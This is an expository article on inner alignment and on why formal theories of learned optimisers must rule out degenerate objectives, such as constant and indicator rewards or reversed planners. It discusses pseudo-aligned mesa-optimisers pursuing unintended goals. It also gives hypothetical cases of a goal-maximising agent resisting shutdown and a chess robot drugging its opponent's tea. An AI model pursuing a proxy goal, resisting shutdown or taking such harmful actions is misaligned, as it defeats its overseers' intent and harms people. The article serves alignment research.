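# Ruling out degenerate objectives in formal theories of learned optimisers

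## What a learned optimiser is and what its objective is supposed to be

Engineers train a machine-learning model by scoring it against a criterion and adjusting it until it scores well. The trained model may itself search for outputs that do well on a criterion, and nothing guarantees that the two criteria coincide. In AI safety research, inner alignment is the problem of determining when they do.

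Asking what a model's objective is assumes that it has one objective rather than another. An objective here is any rule that assigns scores to outcomes or to behaviour. The assumption is hard to establish because every behaviour is optimal for some such rule. For instance, a rule that gives all outcomes the same score makes every course of action equally good. An objective is degenerate if it fits a system's behaviour only because it would fit any behaviour, or because it restates that behaviour. A formal theory of learned optimisers needs conditions that exclude degenerate objectives, and this need already arises in the field's first definitions.

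### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced most of those definitions. Programmers ordinarily build a model by specifying an objective function and running a learning algorithm, typically gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in small steps that improve its score on that function. The learning algorithm is the base optimiser, and the criterion by which it selects among models is the base objective. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from numerical rewards for its actions, the base objective is generally the expected total reward. Elsewhere it is usually the negative of a loss function, which measures the model's errors.

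A trained model can be an optimiser too. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser if it explicitly represents an objective function and searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on it. A trained model of this kind is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek prefix chosen as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. Many models will not be mesa-optimisers. For example, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a search procedure for that game. The best chess and Go programs of 2019 relied on search that their programmers had built in. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network without built-in search would have to learn something like it to play chess well.

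If the mesa-optimiser finds the best policy for its own objective, the relation between the two levels is as follows:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π_θ for the policy (the way of acting) that a model with those parameters follows, and 𝔼 for the expected value. The base optimiser chooses θ based on the resulting policy. The mesa-objective affects the first expression only through π_θ, so training can produce any mesa-objective whose policy scores well on the training data. Once training ends, the model's output no longer depends on the base objective.

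What a model pursues can therefore differ from what its programmers want in two ways. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match the programmers' intended goal. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and it arises only for mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser robustly aligned if its objective matches the base objective across different distributions of data, and pseudo-aligned if the two match on past training data but not on all the data the model might encounter later.

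Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective, O_base, gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative, O_alt, gives 1 if the agent reaches something red and 0 otherwise. The table shows the score each objective gives to four places where the agent might end up.

| Where the agent ends up | O_base | O_alt | Possible in training? |
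|---|---|---|---|
| A red door | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A place with no door and nothing red | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A blue door | 1 | 0 | No |
| A red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 | No |

The two columns agree in training, and no amount of further training on the same mazes would separate them. Suppose the engineers then move the agent to mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent may head for the blue doors, which would be robust alignment on this test. It may head just as competently for the red objects, which would reveal pseudo-alignment. It may also fail to find its way to anything. The second outcome is the distinctive worry, because the agent can still solve mazes in the new setting but no longer pursues doors.

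More informative data would not always help. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective depends only on whether the lamp is lit. The delay between press and reward shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a model that maximises button presses and a model that maximises lamplight press the button equally often, so a base optimiser that selects on output alone cannot favour one over the other.

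This account is still the standard one. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also says that the two objectives need to agree only on the training data, and it gives the usual example from nature. Evolution selected humans for leaving offspring, but humans act for pleasure, love and curiosity. Hubinger and colleagues use the same analogy, which they call evocative but do not expect to survive close scrutiny.

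### Policies, rewards and the inference from behaviour to objective

In the maze example, the reader knows in advance which two objectives to consider. In practice, an observer has a trained model and its behaviour, and must infer the objective from them. The tools for doing so come from reinforcement learning.

A policy is a rule for acting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines it as a mapping from the history of past actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. A reward function supplies a number at every time step, and the agent's task is to maximise the average of these numbers or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. A utility function is a more general notion from decision theory that assigns a number to each possible outcome, which may be an entire history. In that theory, a rational agent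 picks the action with the highest expected utility. One way to get a history's utility is to add up its discounted rewards.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the founding paper of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), describes the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed IRL partly to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They first characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

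That set always has more than one member. A reward of zero everywhere belongs to it whatever the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function, an observation they trace to Russell in 1998. A different model of the agent narrows the set, but not to a single member. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats agents that choose better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best. For such agents, behaviour in one environment determines a reward over states and actions only up to a "potential", a quantity attached to each state. Adding the current state's potential to the reward at each step and subtracting the discounted expected potential of the next state leaves the policy unchanged. Collecting more data does not remove this ambiguity.

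This is often harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who needs a reward function only to compute an optimal policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Inner alignment allows fewer substitutes, because it concerns what a model will do in situations unlike those in its training. The same policy is optimal under O_base and O_alt in every maze with red doors, but the example matters because the two objectives differ in other mazes.

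### The behavioural objective of a bottle cap

Besides the mesa-objective, which a mesa-optimiser actually uses in its search, Hubinger and colleagues define a behavioural objective. Informally, this is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover.

They took the idea from Leike and colleagues, who had proposed training a reward model from human feedback and then training an agent on it. Leike and colleagues used the idea for a different purpose, to define a mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the reward model. Their "reward-result gap" is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect IRL would recover from the agent's policy. One cause of the gap is that the agent fails to learn. An agent that explores too little may never find the best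 policy for a good reward, and it then seems to be optimising something else.

If IRL takes the observed behaviour to be optimal, it treats the agent's mistakes as aims. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger bases several further definitions on the behavioural objective, and says that the optimal policy for that objective is what the agent would do if it never made a mistake. A reviewer of the post objected that it is far from clear what "perfect" IRL is. An agent with good aims can still blunder catastrophically, so a procedure that recovers its aims would need to tell blunders from choices. The non-uniqueness results add to the objection. The definition refers to a single objective that IRL recovers, but many reward functions are compatible with a policy even given unlimited data on it, so "perfect" cannot mean merely "with unlimited data".

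Hubinger and colleagues recognised that their definition of a behavioural objective is too broad. Arguably, they write, every possible system has one, including bricks and bottle caps. For a system that is not an optimiser, the appropriate behavioural objective may be one that gives 1 if the system takes the actions it in fact takes and 0 otherwise. By definition, a bottle cap perfectly "optimises" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap in any situation. They conclude that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful.

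For the formal construction, they cite Leike and colleagues, who used it to show that a suitable reward function exists in principle. Let H be the set of histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, then some reward function makes every optimal policy produce behaviour from H. A trivial example is the function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history lies in H. Leike and colleagues then asked whether a reward model could represent a suitable reward function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data. But H can be any set of histories. If H is instead the set of histories that a bottle cap generates, the same construction yields the bottle cap's objective.

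It would also yield an objective for the maze agent, namely to behave exactly as it does. Hubinger and colleagues say that an optimiser is "more likely" to have a meaningful behavioural objective, because its outputs are systematically selected and may look like coherent attempts to move the world in some direction. This is a reason to expect that a better candidate exists, but it doesn't provide a rule for preferring that candidate to the trivial one, which fits the agent's behaviour just as well.

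### Why the definition looks inside the system

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser by its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't run a search. The optimiser is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold the water.

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against a definition on which a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets this definition, since without it the water in the bottle would spill or evaporate. Filan credits this example largely to Abram Demski. One reply is that a cap does not count because it is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. Filan therefore added a case that is hard to describe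 either way. His liver is complicated, and without it he would earn nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance. He wanted a definition that refers to the algorithm a system runs, so that one could recognise an optimiser by inspecting it before running it.

Hubinger gave further reasons in a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. A model that searches and a model that applies learned heuristics may behave identically throughout training and then generalise very differently. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Estimating how strongly those biases favour optimisers requires knowing an optimiser's internal properties, such as how simple it is. His example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional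 level. It behaved as if it was trying to win, but he guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics and had no very coherent internal objective. If so, it had a behavioural objective but no real mesa-objective.

An optimiser's objective can be hard to identify even when its internals are visible. Filan described a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which holds the length of the path, and a procedure called "my_maximizer", which minimises whatever it receives because of a programmer's error. The program therefore finds short paths. Hubinger answered that its mesa-objective is the negative of the function labelled as utility, and that an interpreter who could see only the labels would get it backwards. His answer is surely right for this program, but he had to work out what the parts do together, and the definition does not say how to do that for an arbitrary network. Hubinger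 and colleagues had acknowledged in 2019 that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and Filan wrote in a later review of his own post that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed the structural definition he had asked for.

The framework also rests on the assumption, which Hubinger and colleagues state in a footnote, that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They are worried about optimisation towards some coherent but unsafe objective. They consider the assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. The definition itself requires only that the model represent an objective and search for outputs that score well on it, and it places no limit on what the objective may be. A model that searched for whichever action matched a stored list of its own actions would satisfy the definition as well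 as one that searched for doors. The framework therefore leaves open which objectives a theory may attribute to a model, and on what grounds.

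## Objectives that fit any behaviour and how they are built

Several constructions yield an objective that fits any system's behaviour. One gives the system the objective of behaving exactly as it does, as in the bottle cap example. Others give every outcome the same score, rank whole histories, or change the assumptions about how the agent plans or what world it believes it is in. A condition that excludes one of these constructions may not exclude the others.

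### Constant rewards and indicator rewards

A very small world is enough to show the two simplest constructions. An agent is in state A or state B. In either state it can stay or switch to the other, and its action always succeeds. A reward function R(s,a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. The agent collects a reward at every step for ever, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ is then

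$$V_R^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state, and uniquely optimal if it is the only such policy. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, so with two states and two actions there are four: always stay, always switch, go to A and remain there, and go to B and remain there.

A constant objective sets R(s,a) = c for every state and action. Every policy has the value c/(1 − γ), or 10c, from both states, so all four policies are optimal, as is any policy that chooses its actions at random. Ng and Russell found that the zero reward, the case c = 0, is among the solutions for every policy. A constant reward fits any behaviour but gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

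An indicator reward does give such a reason. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it for any policy π as follows:

$$R_{\pi}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the four policies of the two-state world, the definition gives these rewards:

| Policy | R(A, stay) | R(A, switch) | R(B, stay) | R(B, switch) |
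|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next table shows the value of each policy under each of these rewards, with the value from A before the slash and the value from B after it.

| Indicator reward for | Always stay | Always switch | Go to A | Go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 9 | 9 / 10 |
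| Always switch | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Go to A | 10 / 0 | 4.7 / 5.3 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Go to B | 0 / 10 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 |

In each row, only the policy used to define the reward has the value 10 from both states. The same result holds for any number of states and actions, even if the actions have random effects. An indicator reward is at most 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and π attains that value from every state. A policy that departs from π in some state earns 0 on its first step from there and at most 1 on each later step, so its value from that state is at least 1 below the maximum.

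Uniqueness depends on considering every starting state. If the agent always starts in A, the policies "always stay" and "go to A" produce the same behaviour, because neither ever leaves A. They differ only in what the agent would do in B, which it never reaches, so no reward can favour one over the other.

Early IRL algorithms, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe them, looked for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the most. This criterion excludes degenerate rewards that are constant, because all policies perform equally well under them, but it does not exclude indicator rewards. Under an indicator reward, every other policy earns at least one unit less than the observed policy from some starting state.

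One also cannot recognise a degenerate reward by inspecting its values. The indicator reward for "go to A" is the same function as a reward of 1 for ending the step in A, which is a sensible goal. The two descriptions give different rewards only if someone changes what the actions do. The construction guarantees that some reward of this form exists for every policy, including those for which nobody can think of a sensible goal. It needs a reward that depends on the action as well as the state. If the reward depended only on the state, two of the four policies would not be uniquely optimal for any reward.

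### Utility functions over whole histories

The argument for indicator rewards relied on the interaction never ending. Suppose instead that the episode ends as soon as the agent stays in A, and the agent receives the indicator reward for "always stay". An agent that starts in A and follows this policy collects 1 before the episode ends. If it switches to B and stays there, it forgoes one reward but collects 1 at every later step, for a total value of 9. The policy is therefore not optimal for its own indicator reward, because deviating from it keeps the episode going and lets the agent collect more rewards.

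The reward for histories in a set H, which Leike and colleagues used, does not have this flaw, because one departure can cost the agent all later rewards. To get an objective for a policy π, let H_π be the set of histories in which every action is the one π would have taken at that point. The corresponding utility function is

$$U_{\pi}(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H_{\pi} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

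In the example, staying in A now earns 1 and switching earns nothing, either immediately or later. The construction also covers policies that depend on memory, because it scores whole histories.

Utility functions of this kind became prominent in AI safety through a dispute about coherence arguments. These arguments start from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. An agent that pays a penny to exchange an orange for a pear, another to exchange the pear for a plum and a third to get the orange back has lost three pennies and gained nothing. The arguments' conclusion is that agents that avoid such losses behave as if they maximised the expected value of some utility function. Some readers inferred that advanced AI systems must pursue goals.

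Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion does not follow. According to Grace (2021), his objection starts from an observation others had already made, that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. His example is a robot that just twitches. It maximises a function that equals 1 whenever the robot does what it would in fact do given its history, and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about a single observed history. Any such history is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates it above all others. Even the circular trade in fruit is consistent with coherence if the agent's utility function ranks it above every other course of events.

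The robot's utility function assigns maximum utility to whatever the robot's policy does in each situation, so it adds no predictions to those the policy already gives. This is different from a desire to twitch. An agent that maximised the number of its twitches would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. The robot has no such reason, because its utility function also assigns maximum utility to whatever it does while someone reaches for the switch.

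The construction also works without actions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, defines a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual causal consequences of an object's behaviour and 0 to any others it might have had. Every object in the universe perfectly maximises this function. The reply accepts that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed, but argues that behaviour will seem goal-directed to an observer if it is a good idea for that observer to model the system as a maximiser. That seems right, but it changes the question from whether a suitable utility function exists to whether it is useful, and usefulness then needs a definition.

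Defenders of coherence arguments can also reply that training grades systems on results, and will therefore eliminate systems that keep returning to where they started. This may be a good reason to expect trained systems to care about results, but it relies on facts about training, not on coherence alone.

### Planners that ignore or reverse the objective

All these constructions assume that the agent does what is best by its own objective. People often do not, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer about someone whose degree of rationality is unknown. They represent a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1, and p is a planner that maps any reward function to a deterministic policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann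 also assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and how the environment works, so further observation would add nothing.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof is to let p return π whatever reward it receives. Compatibility with behaviour therefore puts no restriction on the reward. The converse half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward makes it do so.

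Three degenerate pairs show what this permits:

- The indifferent planner p_π returns π for every reward, so it can go with the zero reward. The pair (p_π, 0) describes a person who wants nothing and acts in this way regardless.
- The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Given the indicator reward R_π, that action is π(s) in every state. The pair (p_g, R_π) describes a fully rational person whose only aim is to do what they do. (Greed costs nothing here, because π also earns the highest possible total reward.)
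- The anti-greedy planner −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given −R_π, which is −1 for the action π takes and 0 for all others, it again picks π(s). The pair (−p_g, −R_π) describes a person who gets everything wrong.

The reversal works for any planner p. The planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so whenever (p, R) is compatible with a policy, (−p, −R) is too. In the two-state world, an observer who sees the agent go to A and stay there may conclude that it values being in A and plans perfectly. The same behaviour fits an agent that values being anywhere but A and always chooses the worst available plan.

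A psychology experiment on anchoring, which Armstrong and Mindermann use for another purpose, shows why this is a practical difficulty. Irrelevant information, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. Most observers would say that the participants wanted good value and that the digits biased them. Under the greedy pair, the participants wanted to pay exactly these prices, including the digits' effect on them, and had no bias. Under the anti-greedy pair, they acted against their interests every time. All three descriptions fit the same behaviour, so the prices cannot settle which is right.

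The ambiguity matters most for an agent that tries to help someone by maximising the reward it has inferred. The regret of a policy is the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some possible reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. In the two-state world, a deterministic helper can have the largest regret possible with rewards between −1 and 1. If the true reward is −1 for the actions it chooses and +1 for the others, its value is −10, whereas a helper that did the opposite in both states would have a value of +10.

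An observer who reasons with probabilities meets the same obstacle. The probability of a policy given a reward is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), a prior probability for each planner. Standard IRL supplies one by assuming that people act optimally, or that they choose better actions with higher probability. Preferring simple pairs does not remove the need for such an assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann also argue. They conclude that an observer must bring "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that people who agree in judging one another irrational must already share some.

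Hubinger and colleagues also make an assumption of this kind in their equation for a mesa-optimiser, in which the model chooses the best policy for its mesa-objective. This excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners but not indicator rewards, which don't require an irrational planner.

### Which policies are uniquely optimal for some goal

Armstrong and Mindermann keep the environment fixed and vary the planner, whereas McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, vary the environment for a fixed planner. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer explains a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. They regard this as an optional way of describing a system, not a property the system has.

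In their framework, a system produces an action and receives a sensor value at every time step, and the sets of possible actions and sensor values are finite. The system's policy specifies how it would respond, perhaps at random, to every possible sequence of sensor values. The observer attributes to the system a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that takes the system's actions and returns sensor values, together with a signal of success or failure that the system cannot see. The attributed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. A teleo-environment thus represents what the system believes as well as what it wants, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

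Every policy is optimal for at least one teleo-environment, because in the "doom" environment success never occurs and all policies succeed with probability zero. This amounts to a constant objective. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask which policies are better than every other policy for some teleo-environment. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they prove that these are exactly the deterministic ones.

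The first half shows that a policy π that is ever random cannot be uniquely optimal. If π is random, there is some history after which it draws its next action from a distribution over at least two actions. Such a distribution is a weighted average of two different distributions. Let π′ use one of them at that point and π″ the other, and let both agree with π everywhere else. Then π is a mixture of π′ and π″ with some weight α between 0 and 1. Writing P(π, ε) for the probability that π succeeds in teleo-environment ε, we get

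$$P(\pi,\varepsilon) = \alpha\, P(\pi',\varepsilon) + (1-\alpha)\, P(\pi'',\varepsilon)$$

An average cannot be greater than both of the numbers it averages, so π′ or π″ does at least as well as π, whatever ε is.

For the other half, McGregor and colleagues construct a testing environment for any deterministic policy π. At each step it returns a sensor value uniformly at random and signals success with probability 3/4. It continues as long as the system acts as π would, and after any other action it becomes the doom environment. The policy π has a 3/4 chance of success at every step forever, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1.

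Any other policy has some chance of failure. Suppose it first differs from π after k steps along some sequence of m possible sensor values, and let q be the probability that it then takes a wrong action. The environment produces each step of that sequence without success with probability 1/(4m). It withholds success at the step of the wrong action with probability 1/4, and after that success is impossible. The probability of failure is therefore at least

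$$\frac{q}{4}\left(\frac{1}{4m}\right)^{k}$$

which is greater than zero. With two sensor values, a policy that matches π for three steps and then certainly errs fails with a probability of at least 1 in 2,048. That is a slim margin, but uniqueness requires no more.

The figure of 3/4 is arbitrary, although 0 and 1 would not work. If success were ever certain, the system's later actions would not matter and many policies would tie. The environment must also be able to return every sensor value at every step on which the system has followed π, because the response to an impossible input does not matter, just as the action an agent would take in B does not matter if it never leaves A.

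The testing environment combines an indicator objective with a belief, attributed to the system, that it must act exactly as it does or lose all chance of success. Requiring beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in would not exclude this attribution. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible interaction the rest of the policy is optimal for a correspondingly updated teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added condition that success has not yet occurred. A testing environment easily meets the requirement, because after each correct action it becomes the testing environment for the rest of the policy.

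McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", though they do not consider it mathematically surprising. It shows that the only behavioural sign that a system is optimal for some goal is determinism, which a clock and a program that recites the digits of π also have. An observer therefore cannot test whether a system is an agent by checking whether its behaviour is optimal for some goal. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for the Bayesian method that Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 for telling agents from devices. That method assumes that the two classes are already defined, and the theorem shows that "optimal for some goal" cannot define them.

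The result covers all possible policies, but it can fail if the system is limited. McGregor and colleagues adapt a standard puzzle about an absent-minded driver, who must turn off a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether he has passed any. With no memory, he must continue with the same probability p at each exit, so his chance of passing the first and taking the second is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The single best policy for him is therefore random, and it succeeds a quarter of the time, whereas a driver with a memory would always succeed.

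Limits of this kind change which policies a goal can single out, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that they may also help to distinguish good attributions from bad ones. Their framework identifies only which attributions are consistent. They doubt it will ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it must act exactly as it does, but the formalism does not rank that explanation below others.

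### Redundant rewards that do no harm

Many changes to a reward function alter its numbers without changing which behaviour is optimal. A theory of objectives has to distinguish these changes from degeneracy, since there is no point in requiring an observer to choose between rewards that differ only in their units.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number k multiplies the value of every policy by k. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ), provided that the interaction never ends. Potential shaping is less obvious. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, and s′ is the next state, the new reward is

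$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

Over a whole history, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, leaving only Φ(s₀). The value of every policy from s₀ rises by Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change. Adding a constant is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

Rewards that these operations can turn into each other form an equivalence class, and all rewards in a class produce the same ranking of policies. Rewards in the same class can look very different. The table shows the effect of applying the potential Φ(A) = 10, Φ(B) = 0 to two rewards in the two-state world.

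| Reward | (A, stay) | (A, switch) | (B, stay) | (B, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator for "go to A" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same with the potential | 2 | 10 | 0 | −8 |
| Zero reward with the potential | 1 | 10 | 0 | −9 |

In the middle row, "go to A" is uniquely optimal, even though the reward seems to encourage the agent to leave A and to punish it for coming back. The value of "go to A" is 20 from A and 10 from B, whereas moving from A to B and staying there earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards.

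The four numbers in the last row are all different, but every policy has the value 10 from A and 0 from B, so every policy is optimal. A rule that forbids constant functions would not exclude this reward. An exclusion condition therefore has to apply to whole equivalence classes. The class of the zero reward contains every reward that consists of a potential alone.

Replacing a reward with another from its class does no harm, because an agent that maximises either one acts equally well by the standard of the other. Replacing a person's true reward with a degenerate alternative can do harm. A zero reward gives a helper no guidance, and the negative of the true reward leads it to do as badly as possible. The harm from an indicator reward is less obvious, since it makes the helper copy the person's behaviour, including their mistakes.

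Potential shaping is harmless only if the planner takes all later rewards into account. A greedy agent given the reward in the middle row would compare 2 with 10 in A and 0 with −8 in B, so it would go to B from either state.

Whether two rewards are equivalent also depends on the environment. Rewards that are equivalent in training can stop being equivalent if the effects of the actions change, even when the reward values stay fixed. Suppose the two-state world is changed so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. Under the original indicator reward, the agent should still choose "stay" in A and "switch" in B. Under the reward in the middle row, it should now choose "switch" in A and "stay" in B, because "switch" in A earns 10 at every step without leaving A.

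Observation can help with this last ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh, who distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One comes from rescaling a reward or adding a constant, and is harmless. An observer can remove the other by watching optimal behaviour in environments with every possible dynamics. The ambiguity between planners is neither harmless nor removable in this way. An agent with the pair (−p, −R) behaves exactly like one with (p, R) in every environment, so an observer who does not know how the agent plans could watch it in all of them and still not know what it wants.

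## Why claims about inner alignment lose their content when such objectives are allowed

Researchers make four main kinds of claim about a trained model's goals: that it has an objective, that its objective matches the base objective, that the best policy for its objective would be acceptable, and that it competently pursues the wrong goal. Such a claim is informative only if it would be false of some models. Suppose a theory allows constant objectives, which score everything equally, and indicator objectives, which give 1 for the actions a system takes and 0 for all others. Each of the four claims then becomes true of every model, false of every model, a restatement of how well the model performs, or too indefinite to assess.

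### Having an objective, and having the right one

Under a behavioural definition, a model has an objective if its policy is optimal for some objective that the theory allows. If the theory allows even one constant objective, every policy has an objective, including one that acts at random. Requiring the policy to be the only optimal one rules out constant objectives, but there is still an indicator objective for every deterministic policy. An engineer who learns that a maze agent has an objective in this sense can't conclude that it will look for anything if the doors change colour.

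The claim that a model has a mesa-objective is stronger, because it applies only to models that run a search. In a comment on his 2020 post on terminology, Hubinger confirmed that he meant systems "mechanistically implementing search", and said he probably wouldn't count a bag of heuristics unless the heuristics guided a planning process. The search requirement excludes bottle caps, but the other three claims can still lose their content when the criterion inside the search is degenerate.

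Consider the claim that the two objectives match. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes to its red door and the agent always takes the left one.

| Objective | Left route to the door | Right route to the door | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| O_base: reach a door | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| O_alt: reach something red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant objective | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indicator objective | 1 | 0 | 0 |

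The agent gets the top score in every row. The constant objective differs from O_base on staying put, and the indicator objective differs from it on the right route. So whether the agent's objective matches the base objective depends on which row we choose, and the agent's behaviour gives no reason to choose one over another.

Claims about inner alignment still lose their content if a theorist declines to choose one of the objectives that fit a model's behaviour. The claim that a model is inner aligned could mean that at least one of these objectives matches the base objective. This is true exactly when the behaviour is optimal by the base objective, since the base objective then fits too. Inner alignment would mean only a perfect score, which pseudo-aligned and robustly aligned agents can both achieve in training. The claim could instead mean that every objective that fits the behaviour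 matches the base objective. A constant objective always fits, so the claim would then be false of every model unless the base objective is itself constant.

A commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a post about Hubinger's terminology, argued that it is "strictly incorrect" to speak of "the" mesa-objective of any system. On this view, one must first specify a range of situations, and the candidates are all the objectives consistent with the results of every possible experiment within that range. Specifying the range makes the claim more precise, but it does not remove the degenerate candidates. A constant objective is consistent with any result, and a narrower range only leaves more candidates. The commenter's test for whether a system coherently pursues a goal is whether the experiments yield a "nontrivial" utility function, but this test requires deciding beforehand which functions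 are trivial.

### The best policy for the model's objective

Hubinger published *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* in November 2020 to settle how the field's terms fit together. The post defines seven of them:

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans. |
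| Outer alignment | All models that perform optimally on the objective function, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. |
| Robustness | The agent performs well on its base objective even outside the training distribution. |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with its base objective. |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioural objective even outside the training distribution. |
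| Inner alignment | The optimal policy for the mesa-optimiser's mesa-objective is impact aligned with its base objective. |

The definitions are meant to divide the problem into parts. Inner alignment implies objective robustness. Objective robustness and outer alignment together imply intent alignment. Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment.

A commenter's example shows why defining alignment through an optimal policy could be useful. A weak robot whose objective is to beat someone at chess may play good moves, while a stronger robot with the same objective may work out how to drug its opponent's tea. If the optimal policy includes drugging the tea, the objective is unacceptable for both robots, and an engineer can learn this from the objective before anyone builds the stronger one.

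Inner alignment needs some interpretation before one can test it. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* points out that Hubinger defines impact alignment only in relation to humans, so the phrase "impact aligned with the base objective" has no stated meaning. The natural reading is that the policy performs well on the base objective.

Take the two-state world again, with a base objective that gives 1 for every step that ends in A and a discount factor of 0.9. If the model's mesa-objective is constant, every policy is optimal for it. One optimal policy goes to A and stays there, which is worth 10 by the base objective. Another goes to B and stays there, which is worth 0. "The optimal policy" therefore does not pick out a policy, and each way of repairing the definition has a cost:

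- If one acceptable optimal policy is enough, every model with a constant mesa-objective is inner aligned, including one that always goes to B.
- If all optimal policies must be acceptable, no such model is inner aligned, including one that always goes to A.
- If only the policy that the model follows counts, the verdict depends on its behaviour and the mesa-objective plays no part.

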